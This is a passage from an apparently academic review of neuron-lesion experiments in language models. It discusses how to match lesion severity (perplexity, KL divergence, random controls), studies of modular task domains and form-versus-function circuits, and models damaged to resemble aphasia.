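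We also learn very little from matched perplexity about the constructions that are difficult for a language model, because they are rare in ordinary text, as *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples* (2020) points out. Suppose a construction determines one token in 500, and a lesion adds 2 to the loss on those tokens, making each about seven times less probable. The average loss rises by 0.004 and perplexity by 0.4%. Two lesions could easily match in perplexity to within 0.4% even if only one of them ruined the construction.

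### One corpus and one severity

Kong and colleagues matched their lesions on WikiText-2 alone. Two lesions that impair the prediction of Wikipedia articles equally could still differ in how much they impair the prediction of conversation or fiction. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports a similar problem in comparing models trained on different collections of text. Changing the text used to measure the loss could exaggerate one collection's advantage or reverse it.

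The risk may be greater here because the researchers also used WikiText-2 to rank the neurons. They chose target neurons for their unusual behaviour on Wikipedia text, so the target lesion may harm that kind of text more than others. The control would then be too severe for other text, which would exaggerate how much it harms performance on the science and common-sense tests. This would not explain why the control left grammar intact.

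Measuring perplexity under both lesions on several other corpora would show how well the match holds. A stricter test would match the lesions on the grammatical sentences in the grammar benchmark. If both lesions left those sentences equally probable on average, a large difference in accuracy would probably come from the probabilities the model assigns to the ungrammatical versions.

The benchmark results also come from only one lesion size in each model, the top 1%. Damage often grows out of proportion to lesion size. In the study of agreement units, random lesions of 5% lowered accuracy more than seven times as much as random lesions of 1%. A target lesion and a much larger control lesion could therefore produce equal perplexity but have very different effects if both were made slightly larger or smaller.

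Researchers could deal with this by lesioning 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the neurons, matching a control to each, and plotting the grammar score against perplexity for both kinds of lesion. If the target neurons are specialised for grammar, the curve for lesioning them should lie below the control curve at every perplexity until both approach chance. The same results would supply the points for a state-trace plot. The lighter lesions would be especially useful because TSE scores were already near chance in Llama and Mistral at 1%.

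### Loss and benchmark accuracy

Matching on perplexity assumes that equal loss normally goes with equal ability. Some evidence supports this for undamaged models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* notes that models with the same pretraining loss tend to perform equally well on other tasks, even if they differ in size or amount of training text, but it calls the relationship "far from absolute". *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of such evidence, reports that the correspondence holds across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer as long as the training data stay the same. The review also cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably as models grow.

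Lesioned copies of one model share their training data, so by this rule they should have similar abilities at equal loss. Llama's two lesioned copies still differed by more than 30 points on TSE. But the rule describes models that reached their loss through training, and a lesion can produce combinations of strengths and weaknesses that training rarely would.

If all damage is of one kind, accuracy on a task may still fall suddenly at a certain loss, but it should do so at the same loss after either lesion. A sudden drop therefore can't explain why two lesions with equal perplexity differ in accuracy. It could explain the difference if the match is inexact, because a small difference in perplexity could then cause a large difference in accuracy.

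Floor effects are the extreme case, since a model that is already at chance can't do much worse. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got none of 200 arithmetic problems right. No ablation could lower that score, but removing single attention heads substantially changed the average log-probability of the correct answer, which was −7.44 before ablation.

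*A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) tested 435 small models on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question. The models' accuracy took at most ten distinct values, all within five questions of 24.2%, although the probabilities they gave to the options differed on every question. The letter with the highest probability hardly ever changed. Judged by accuracy alone, the models would have looked almost identical.

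Kong and colleagues' scores are mostly well above chance, except on TSE after the target lesion. Scores near chance have little room to fall, which would make the effect on grammar look smaller than it is and so bias the result against their conclusion. Reporting margins as well would make both kinds of test more informative. A margin is the difference in log-probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentence, or between the right answer and the best wrong one, and it can keep falling after accuracy has reached chance.

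### A random control with equal perplexity

Kong and colleagues used two controls, but neither was a random set of neurons matched in perplexity. Their matched control used neurons from the bottom of the ranking, which may matter less for grammar than typical neurons do. Comparing the top neurons with these could make the top ones look more unusual than they are.

Suppose researchers ablated random neurons from outside the top 1% of Llama's ranking until perplexity matched that of the target lesion. If the model still scored about 85% on TSE, the Wasserstein neurons would be more important for grammar than neurons in general. If it scored 70%, about half of the gap between the target lesion and the published control would exist because the control's low-ranked neurons matter unusually little for grammar.

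The same control, lesioning random neurons until the model reaches the same perplexity, would help with the arithmetic problem. If this harmed the other tasks as much as lesioning the low-ranked neurons did, the low-ranked neurons would have no special role in those tasks, and the results would show specialisation only in the Wasserstein neurons.

One random set would not be enough for comparison. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) measures how much lesioning sets of neurons linked to 16 constructs raises the loss, compared with lesioning random sets of equal size. A few random sets happened to include neurons that the whole model relies on, so the random results had a long tail. Their spread kept growing as the researchers drew more sets, so the researchers compared each lesion with the random average instead of dividing by the spread.

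They also tested each construct's neurons against 320 random sets. At the end of training, the neurons for 8 of the 16 constructs did more harm than every random set. The smallest p-value this comparison can give is 1 in 321. With ten random sets, as in Kong and colleagues' size-matched control, the smallest is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Matching on perplexity would shorten the tail, because researchers would stop adding neurons to a set once ablating it raised perplexity enough. A set that included a critical neuron would therefore stay small. Hundreds of matched sets would require many evaluations, but measuring perplexity takes far less compute than running the benchmarks, and researchers could run them on only some of the sets.

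*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) comes close to this design. It reports a small group of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model's performance collapse. Removing the same number of random neurons did much less harm, even when they came from the same type of component. Removing the neurons with the largest weights did more harm than removing random ones, but less than removing the keystone neurons. The researchers then removed more and more random neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct until the damage was comparable. All four benchmark scores reached zero only when they had removed nearly 10% of the neurons.

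This random control, matched on performance, shows how much more the model depends on the keystone neurons than on typical ones. It can't show what the keystone neurons do, because a model that scores zero on every test has the same profile whichever neurons it lost. That would require matching the models at a milder level of damage, where their scores could still differ.

### Grammaticality and probability

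Perplexity and grammar scores both come from the probabilities that the model gives to words, so they might measure nearly the same thing, or a grammar score might reflect how likely a sentence is rather than whether it is grammatical.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why minimal pairs can separate the two. In their account, a speaker first has a message, then puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the chance of an error, and K the number of errors the speaker could make at that step. For a grammatical sentence s, and a version s′ with one error, their assumptions give approximately

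log P(s) = log P(m) + log(1 − ε)

log P(s′) = log P(m) + log(1 − ε) + log(ε/K)

The difference is log(K/ε), which doesn't depend on the message. An unlikely message lowers the probability of both sentences equally, so it doesn't affect which one the model gives the higher probability.

The formulas also imply that a lesion could do a lot of harm to grammar while barely raising perplexity. Let K be 10, and suppose a lesion raises ε from 0.01 to 0.1, so that the model gives errors ten times the probability. The margin between the sentences falls from 6.9 to 4.6. The log-probability of the grammatical sentence falls by only 0.095, which raises perplexity by about 0.5% in a sentence of 20 tokens.

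The reverse inference gives less support to the claim that Wasserstein neurons mainly serve syntax. If a lesion doubled perplexity only by shifting probability to ungrammatical text, the model would have to assign about half of its probability to such text at a typical token. Lesioning the top 2% of Llama's neurons doubled its perplexity, but the model still scored 77.5% on BLiMP after the top 1% were lesioned. The neurons probably also help the model choose between grammatical continuations.

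Real sentence pairs rarely match as closely as the formulas assume. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually talk about one moon. With properly paired sentences, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80% of the time. Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the researchers pooled sentences from all the pairs. A random grammatical sentence then ranked above a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, against 50% by chance, even after they adjusted for length and word frequency.

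If the sentences in a pair differ slightly in meaning, a lesion that damages world knowledge can change the pair's grammar score. It could even improve the score, because a model that had lost the information that there is usually one moon might stop assigning the higher probability to "The moon emerge". This is one way the control lesions could have raised TSE scores in Llama and Mistral.

Two studies look for grammaticality in the model's internal activity instead of its probabilities. Both use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a sentence's label from that activity. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained one on 50,000 ordinary sentences and versions they had corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. In six models, the probe's scores were better than sentence probability at separating grammatical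 from ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP, but worse at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones. On BLiMP, the probe's scores correlated only weakly with log-probability (0.23 to 0.31).

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested the connection with probability more directly. They built a probe by subtracting the average internal state for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, then used the resulting direction to sort new sentences. They trained one version only on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probe had relied on probability, it would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical and failed on ordinary test sentences. In 25 models, the largest drop in accuracy was 3.19 percentage points.

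So the models represent a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differs from sentence probability, but they don't store the two separately. Wang and colleagues recovered between 51% and 68% of the variation in log-probability from the internal state at the end of a sentence, the kind of state their grammaticality probe used.

Li and Kim also found that probability did better than their probe on some of BLiMP's sets and worse on others. They suggest that grammatical information inside a model doesn't always reach its output, in which case scores based on probability would underestimate what the model represents. A lesion could likewise leave this information intact but prevent the model from using it, and TSE scores would fall in that case as well as when the lesion destroys the information.

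Neither team lesioned its models, but probing could be combined with Kong and colleagues' design, and both probe studies included Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could train one probe on the model with the target lesion and another on the model with the matched control lesion. Each model would need its own probe because a lesion might move the information about grammar to a different direction without destroying it. If the probe failed only after the target lesion, that lesion would have removed or scrambled the information. If the probes worked after both lesions, it would be more likely that the Wasserstein neurons help turn the information into predictions.

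The second result wouldn't be surprising. Wang and colleagues found with probes that small random subsets of neurons also carried some of the signal, although about ten well-chosen neurons carried much more than ten random ones. Information spread this widely could easily survive the loss of 1% of the neurons in one part of each layer.

### Other quantities to match on

Perplexity considers only the token that actually came next. KL divergence, which compares the lesioned model's whole prediction with the intact model's, takes the other tokens into account. If p is the intact model's probability for a token and q the lesioned model's, then at each position

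KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. KL is zero only if the two predictions are identical.

Suppose the correct token has a probability of 1/4 at two positions, and a lesion changes it to 1/2 at one and 1/8 at the other. The average log-probability is the same as before, so perplexity is still 4. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, KL is 0.131 at the first position and 0.058 at the second. Matching on KL would therefore count both changes, even though they cancel in perplexity.

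KL counts every change in the predictions as damage, including changes that improve them. Like perplexity, it is an average over tokens, so if two lesions have equal KL and one changes the predictions of function words more, the other must change the remaining predictions more.

Another option is to match the activity of the chosen units, for example by selecting control units with similar average activations or by equalising how much the two lesions change the length (norm) of a layer's output vector. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a control of this kind. It measures how often a model corrects an answer that has gone wrong during steering, which means pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction. Ablating 26 latents (features extracted from the model's activations) associated with self-correction lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.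 Ablating random latents with matching activation statistics, in three sets of 26, gave a rate of 4.2%, a rise from the original 3.8% that was too small to distinguish from chance.

Equal activity doesn't guarantee equal harm, because later layers may depend heavily on a small signal and very little on a large one. The researchers therefore also checked the scores of the model's first attempts, which changed by similar amounts after both kinds of ablation. This check makes the result more convincing, although the absolute effect is only one percentage point.

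Matching the models on average task accuracy would measure ability more directly than any of these. But if the average includes the tasks under test, a larger loss on grammar again forces a smaller loss elsewhere. The average should therefore come from a third group of tasks, which must be easy enough for the damaged models to stay above chance. In the layer-removal study by Borobia and colleagues, models with accuracy near chance still differed greatly in perplexity.

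Perplexity is still reasonable to match on for most experiments, because it takes little computation and reflects damage that accuracy misses. Researchers can calculate KL from the same model runs, using the intact model's predictions as a reference, so they could match on perplexity and report KL with little extra computation. If two lesions matched on both measures across several corpora and still produced opposite results, a hidden difference in severity would be much less likely to explain them.

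## Language and three kinds of reasoning in six large models

All of these controls try to equalise the amount of damage before comparing its effects. When researchers study several capabilities, they can instead use the lesion for each capability as a control for the others. They choose one set of units per capability, ablate the sets one at a time, and test the model on every capability after each lesion. The results form a table with a row for each lesion and a column for each test.

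If the units are specialised, the largest losses should appear when a lesion is scored on the test for its own capability. A lesion that does more damage overall would lower scores across its whole row, and a more fragile test would have low scores down its whole column. The researchers chose every set of units for its importance to some task, so the controls are also stricter than random units, which often do almost no harm when lesioned.

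Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, used this design on a vision network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The units were filters, each detecting one visual pattern anywhere in an image. According to Medical Xpress (2022), the researchers ranked the filters by their contribution to each task, lesioned the top 20% for faces or for objects in the last convolutional layer, and tested the network on both tasks after each lesion. They concluded that the network had divided into a system for faces and a system for objects. The division was partial, because the early stages served vision in general and only the final ones were dedicated to faces (MIT News, *An optimized solution for face recognition*).

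### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The largest study of this kind in language models is by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks in four domains:

- language (8 tasks), such as subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented noun
- formal reasoning (20), which covers arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short programs
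- physical reasoning (9), such as deciding whether an object will float or sink
- social reasoning (9), such as inferring what someone feels, wants or believes

The domains correspond to four networks in the human brain, including the network for demanding tasks that Kean and colleagues observed when people searched for rules. Which tasks belong to which domain is partly a hypothesis, since many of them have not been tested on people in a scanner. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. All were further trained to follow instructions.

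Each task consists of pairs of inputs that differ slightly and have different correct answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Both inputs are well formed, unlike the two sentences of a BLiMP pair, and the model has to get both right, so the chance score is 25%. The researchers used a task with a given model only if the model solved at least 60% of the pairs. Average scores by domain ranged from 81% for physical reasoning to 85% for formal reasoning.

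### Attribution patching

To find the neurons that matter for a task, one could replace a neuron's activation on the original input with its activation on the alternative input, see how the answer changes, and repeat this for every neuron. The smallest of these models has 1.3 million MLP neurons, so Han and colleagues estimated all the effects at once with attribution patching:

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂L/∂z

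The two z values are the neuron's activations on the two inputs. L is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the alternative, where logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. ∂L/∂z is the rate at which L changes with the neuron's activation.

Subject-verb agreement, for example, requires "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". The activations and derivatives here are invented.

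| Neuron | After "keys" | After "key" | ∂L/∂z | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Replacing neuron A's activation with its value after "key" would reduce the lead of "are" over "is" by about 0.8. Neuron B distinguishes the two nouns more sharply than A but hardly affects the choice of verb. Neuron C strongly affects that choice but carries no information about grammatical number.

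A localizer could rank B above A because its ranking doesn't reflect how much the answer depends on each neuron. Attribution patching includes this dependence, but it treats the effect as proportional to the change in activation, which is only roughly true.

The researchers calculated the scores at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and summed them over all the pairs in a task. They then kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

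### Overlap between tasks

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks' sets of neurons with the Jaccard index, or intersection over union, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

These percentages look small partly because of how the index works. In the smallest model, two sets of 1,311 neurons with an index of 12.9% share 300 neurons, or 23% of each set. With an index of 3.0%, they share about 76. Two random sets of that size would share one or two on average, so tasks in different domains also share far more neurons than chance would predict.

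The researchers then used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups by their overlap, without giving it the domain labels. The groups matched the domains closely, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Neurons for all four domains tended to occur in the same middle and late layers, but only the language neurons were also common in early layers.

### Lesions tested on other tasks

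The lesion experiment used counterfactual ablation. Suppose the researchers have chosen neurons for subject-verb agreement and want to know whether subtraction depends on them. They give the model "132 − 129 =", but replace the chosen neurons' activations with the ones they have on "130 − 129 =". If the model uses these neurons to subtract, its answer should shift from 3 towards 1.

Replacing a task's own neurons would almost certainly harm that task, so Han and colleagues tested each lesion only on the other 45 tasks. This gave 2,070 combinations of lesion and test. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. All six models showed the same pattern.

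The table gives the average losses by domain, in percentage points. "Own lesions" are those that the researchers chose with tasks from the domain.

| Domain | Own lesions, other tasks in the domain | Own lesions, tasks in other domains | Other domains' lesions, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
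| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The first and last columns show how different lesions affect the same tests. Language tasks lost 20.4 points after language lesions and 0.4 after the others, while formal reasoning tasks lost 32.0 after formal reasoning lesions and 1.9 after the others. The figures for other domains are averages over all three, but formal reasoning supplies 20 of the 38 tasks outside language, so its own figure can't differ much from the average. Language and formal reasoning therefore show a clear crossover, based on many different lesions on each side instead of one.

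The evidence is weaker for social reasoning. Social lesions harmed social tasks more than they harmed other tasks, and more than other lesions harmed social tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146). One reason may be that the nine social tasks have little in common. Working out who is whose boss, judging whether an act is moral and recognising that someone is sad could easily depend on different neurons. The neurons selected for different social tasks did overlap significantly more with each other than with those selected for other tasks, but the lesions don't establish that the shared neurons matter for social reasoning.

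The overall loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 combinations within domains. Many of these pair closely related tasks, such as adding two numbers written in digits and adding two numbers written in words. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average loss of 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 across them, which lowers the ratio from about ten to about eight.

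### Larger lesions and other replacement values

Han and colleagues varied the number of neurons they replaced in one model, Qwen2.5 32B. These averages are in percentage points and appear to weight the four domains equally. The last column is calculated from the published losses.

| Neurons replaced | Loss within domains | Loss across domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
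| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

The researchers infer from the falling ratio that the most specialised neurons are at the top of the ranking and that larger sets include more neurons with general roles. But the difference between own-domain and other-domain losses grows from about 14 points to 26, so removing the added neurons still does more harm within their own domain. The ratio of 12.9 is so high partly because the smallest lesion lowers performance in other domains by only about 1 point, and dividing by such a small number exaggerates selectivity. A lesion of 5% lowers performance in the other domains by almost 17 points, which is more than the smallest lesion lowers it in its own domain.

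The losses also depend heavily on the replacement value. The next table shows the losses in the same model when the researchers replaced the activations of 0.1% of the neurons with values from the alternative input, average values or zero. Each cell gives the loss on other tasks in the same domain, then the loss on tasks in other domains.

| Domain | Alternative input | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
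| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Replacing the neurons' activations with averages or zeros, instead of activations from the alternative input, shrinks the loss within every domain by more than half. Activations from the alternative input contain information about the wrong answer, so they push the model towards it, whereas an average mostly removes information. Most of the 25.9-point loss therefore probably reflects how strongly these neurons can push a model towards a wrong answer, rather than how much the model depends on them. Language and formal reasoning are still clearly separate by this stricter standard, but in the physical and social domains the gap is only about one to three points.

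The results with zeros answer one possible objection to counterfactual ablation, which is that it could miss neurons that many tasks need. If a neuron has the same activation on "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", swapping the two values changes nothing, even if the model couldn't subtract without that neuron. Setting activations to zero would disable such neurons, yet it lowered performance in the other domains by less than one point.

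### Severity without perplexity

Han and colleagues don't report the models' perplexity after any of the lesions. It wouldn't be easy to measure after counterfactual ablation, because ordinary text has no alternative version to take activations from. It would be simple to measure after replacing activations with averages or zeros.

The crossover between language and formal reasoning already rules out the possibility that the lesions differ only in severity. Perplexity would instead help to show how broad a role the "language" neurons have. The model receives every task in the study as text, yet lesioning these neurons lowered scores in the other domains by only half a point, so it can evidently read a problem without them. By contrast, the models that AlKhamissi and colleagues lesioned could no longer produce a sensible sentence.

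Two features of the method could explain this. The researchers scored neurons only at the last token, which favours neurons that help choose the answer over those that process the question. The language tasks also test a narrow range of abilities, since six of the eight depend on agreement in number or gender. If the language lesion raised perplexity only slightly, and mainly on words whose form depends on agreement, the lesioned neurons would serve only a small part of language.

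The one free-text example suggests a somewhat wider role. The researchers asked Qwen2.5 32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, this time setting the top 5% of neurons to zero. After the language lesion, the model got the physics right but made errors in syntax and word forms. After the physical lesion, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions. This is the pattern of a double dissociation, but it comes from a single question.

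### Shared wording and shared answers

Tasks in one domain tend to use similar words, so their neurons might overlap because of vocabulary. Han and colleagues tested this by regrouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best of four similarity measures used a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. Its grouping matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neuron overlap. A measure based on shared vocabulary scored 0.12. In a statistical model that controlled for prompt similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted greater neuron overlap, though the effect was much smaller with the sentence-based measure than with the others.

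As another check, the researchers repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It solved 77% of the language pairs but 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains. Those scores were well below the 25% expected by chance because the model usually preferred the same answer for both inputs. GPT-2 showed some separation between language and reasoning, but little among the three kinds of reasoning. The tasks were worded the same for GPT-2 as for the large models, so wording alone doesn't produce the four groups.

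Neither check accounts for similarity between the answers. Arithmetic tasks end in numbers, for example, and several social tasks end in names of emotions. Neurons that promote numbers would help with many arithmetic tasks whether or not they took part in the calculation, and scores taken just before the answer are likely to pick them out. Results from GPT-2 can't rule this out, because a model that doesn't register the difference between two problems will also show little difference in the activity of its answer neurons.

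The format of the tasks may also explain some of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks give the model two solved examples and then a new case to label. A neuron that helps match a case with a label from the examples could contribute to all seven without encoding anything about physics. Three of the social tasks use the same format, so comparing them with the seven physical tasks would show how much of the overlap comes from the format.

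### Circuits for form and function

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) asked a related question in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* and reached a more negative answer. They compared five tasks about the form of language with five about its use. The form tasks covered subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns, words such as "ever", plurals of invented nouns, and category names, as in "Roses are a type of flower". The function tasks included remembering which object is in which box, choosing a year later than a given one, and naming a country's capital. Arithmetic, which Han's team counts as formal reasoning, would be a function task here.

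The researchers looked for each task's circuit, the smallest part of a network that can do the task nearly as well as the whole. They treated the network as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. A refined form of attribution patching ranked the edges. To test a set of edges, they gave every other edge activations from a contrasting input and calculated

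faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (whole model − corrupted)

where each term is a score for how strongly the model prefers the right answer. In the researchers' illustration, the whole model scores 3.51, a fully corrupted model −2.41 and the circuit 3.29, so the faithfulness is 5.70/5.92, or 0.96. For each task they kept adding edges until faithfulness reached 0.85.

They did this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the circuits contained between 0.4% and 4.75% of a model's edges, depending on the task. The median overlap, by the same index as before, was 0.15 between two form tasks, 0.11 between two function tasks and 0.11 between a form task and a function task. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap, the task of choosing a later year was in the same group as three of the form tasks. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the models have no single network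 for the form of language.

To test whether the function circuits overlapped with the form circuits simply because both kinds of task use sentences, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B versions of the function tasks with almost no language, such as "1842 < 18" for choosing a later year. The overlap hardly changed.

The researchers got a different result with a second measure, each circuit's faithfulness when run on the other tasks. The median was 0.11 between form tasks and 0.14 between function tasks, but only 0.01 for form circuits on function tasks and 0.05 for function circuits on form tasks. Grouping the tasks by these scores separated form from function completely, and the divide was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons. Even so, a typical form circuit recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another form task. Hanna and colleagues suggest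 that form tasks draw on a common pool of mechanisms, and that different combinations of these can do the same task.

### Where the two studies disagree

The headline conclusions of Hanna and colleagues and Han and colleagues conflict more than their data do, partly because the two studies used different units of analysis. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included every MLP block, and connections between MLP blocks made up 69% of the edges that all the circuits shared. Two tasks that use different neurons inside the same block would therefore count as sharing it. Han and colleagues looked for specialisation among the neurons inside these blocks. The circuit study also included a version with single neurons, but it defined a neuron as one entry in a component's output. For an MLP block, each entry combines the contributions of all the neurons inside.

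The size of the sets matters even more. Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of neurons, which can include the most specialised ones and leave out much of what a task requires, whereas a circuit has to include almost all of it. When Han's team widened their sets to 5%, the average overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to the medians of 0.15 and 0.11 in the circuit study. The resemblance may be partly accidental, since the two teams used different units and tasks, but it suggests that the same model could look modular or not depending on whether researchers examine the few most important neurons or the many that a task uses.

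The choice of tasks could also increase the contrast, because a domain will seem more unified if it contains several versions of one task, however the model is organised. Three of the eight language tasks in Han's study test agreement between a determiner and a noun, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that such closely related phenomena share many more units than other parts of grammar do. The five form tasks in the circuit study are more varied.

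Model size is a less likely explanation. The models in the circuit study were smaller, and the comparison with GPT-2 suggests that specialisation might increase with ability. But the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap didn't rise steadily between 24 and 123 billion parameters. It was highest in a model with 32 billion.

In both studies, testing what the units do showed a clearer division than measuring their overlap. In Han's study, tasks in the same domain overlapped about four times as much as tasks in different domains, but lesions did about ten times as much harm within a domain as across domains. Overlap counts every shared unit equally, so many unimportant shared units can hide the separation of a few important ones. For that reason, Hanna and colleagues defend faithfulness across tasks as a valid measure of similarity, although overlap is closer to what brain scans measure.

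### Theory of mind and pragmatics

Two abilities may also share units. In people, the brain regions for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, also help with pragmatics, the understanding of meanings beyond the literal words. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. Across 48 models, those that did better on theory of mind also tended to do better on pragmatics (a correlation of 0.68). More capable models might simply be better at both, so the researchers also lesioned 20 of the models.

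The researchers chose units with localizers adapted from brain research. One localizer expanded AlKhamissi and colleagues' contrast between false beliefs and outdated photographs and added stories about desires. Another used economic games in which a player misjudges someone's intentions. The units were again entries in a layer's output, and the researchers set at most 1% of them to zero. The control lesion removed an equal number of the units that responded least to the same contrast.

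The target lesion lowered scores on both abilities more than the control lesion did. In the researchers' statistical model, theory of mind scores fell by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than under the control, and pragmatics scores fell by 0.30, which was 0.07 more. About three-quarters of each loss therefore also occurred after a lesion to units that didn't distinguish the stories, so general degradation explains a large part of the result. Even the excess could come from a slightly more damaging target lesion, because the researchers matched the lesions only in size.

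Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear loss on BLiMP or on a test of inference between sentences, but their estimates were too uncertain to establish that the lesion impaired pragmatics more than performance on these tests. The lesion also impaired the ability to track objects as they move between containers, about as much as it impaired the social abilities. Stories about false beliefs usually require the reader to remember where an object is, so the shared units might serve the more general skill of tracking objects.

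The result is compatible with Han's, because people use overlapping brain regions for theory of mind and pragmatics, and a scheme based on brain networks would put both in the social domain. But evidence for sharing is harder to interpret than a crossover, since a lesion that impairs two abilities might have hit units they share or separate units for each. Only some of the eight localizers, mainly those based on false beliefs and economic games, produced a clear excess over the control. The localizer closest to pragmatics, which used ironic and deceitful remarks, did not produce one.

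## Models damaged to resemble aphasia

Most of the experiments so far counted right and wrong answers. Neurologists also look at the kinds of mistakes a patient makes, because two people can fail the same number of items in very different ways. Several teams have lesioned language models, sorted the models' mistakes by type, and compared them with those of people with aphasia.

This research mostly concerns two forms of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort, in short phrases that often lack grammatical words and endings. They usually understand much more than they can express. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak at a normal pace but often choose words that don't fit what they mean, such as "foot" for "shoe", according to Live Science's *New study rewrites the role of a major speech hub*. They also have trouble understanding others.

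Two lesions would show a double dissociation of error types if they reproduced these two conditions in a model, with one mainly removing grammatical words and the other mainly producing fluent nonsense. But the kind of error can also change with the amount of damage, so the lesions could produce different errors only because one was more severe.

### Errors as stages of decline

These are invented picture-naming results for three lesions, given as percentages of responses. A semantic error is a word related in meaning to the correct one, such as "goat" for "sheep".

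| Lesion | Correct | Semantic errors | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 5 | 25 |

Lesion A mainly causes semantic errors and lesion B mainly causes silence, but this difference might only reflect how severe the damage is. A model might make semantic errors when the damage is light and fall silent when it is heavy, whichever units it loses. In that case, enlarging lesion A would make it mainly cause silence too.

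Lesion C is harder to explain by severity alone, because it leaves as many correct answers as lesion A but a different mix of errors. If the number of correct answers measured severity, and the mix of errors depended only on severity, A and C would have the same mix. Matching on perplexity follows the same reasoning, but uses perplexity instead of correct answers to measure severity.

### Stroke survivors and a damaged model

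Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, found a progression of this kind in LLaVA-1.6, a model with 13 billion parameters that accepts pictures as well as text. They damaged one of its 40 layers at a time by changing some of the weights:

w′ = w × (1 + ε)

where ε is a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. They varied the layer, the strength of the noise and the share of the layer they disturbed (10% to 90%), which gave 7,200 versions of the model.

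The researchers gave each version two tests for which they also had results from stroke survivors. These were the Philadelphia Naming Test, which uses pictures, and ten sentence-completion and short-answer items from the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test. A program sorted the wrong answers into semantic errors, errors that sound like the target ("sheeb" for "sheep"), errors that resemble it in both meaning and sound ("rat" for "cat"), unrelated words, unrecognisable non-words and failures to respond. Its labels matched those of human raters more than 97% of the time.

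When the researchers added a little noise to 10–20% of a layer, the model still gave mostly correct answers. At 30–50%, the most common mistakes were semantic errors and unrelated words, and at 60–90% the model increasingly failed to respond. So much of the difference between error profiles depends on the amount of damage, as with lesions A and B in the invented example.

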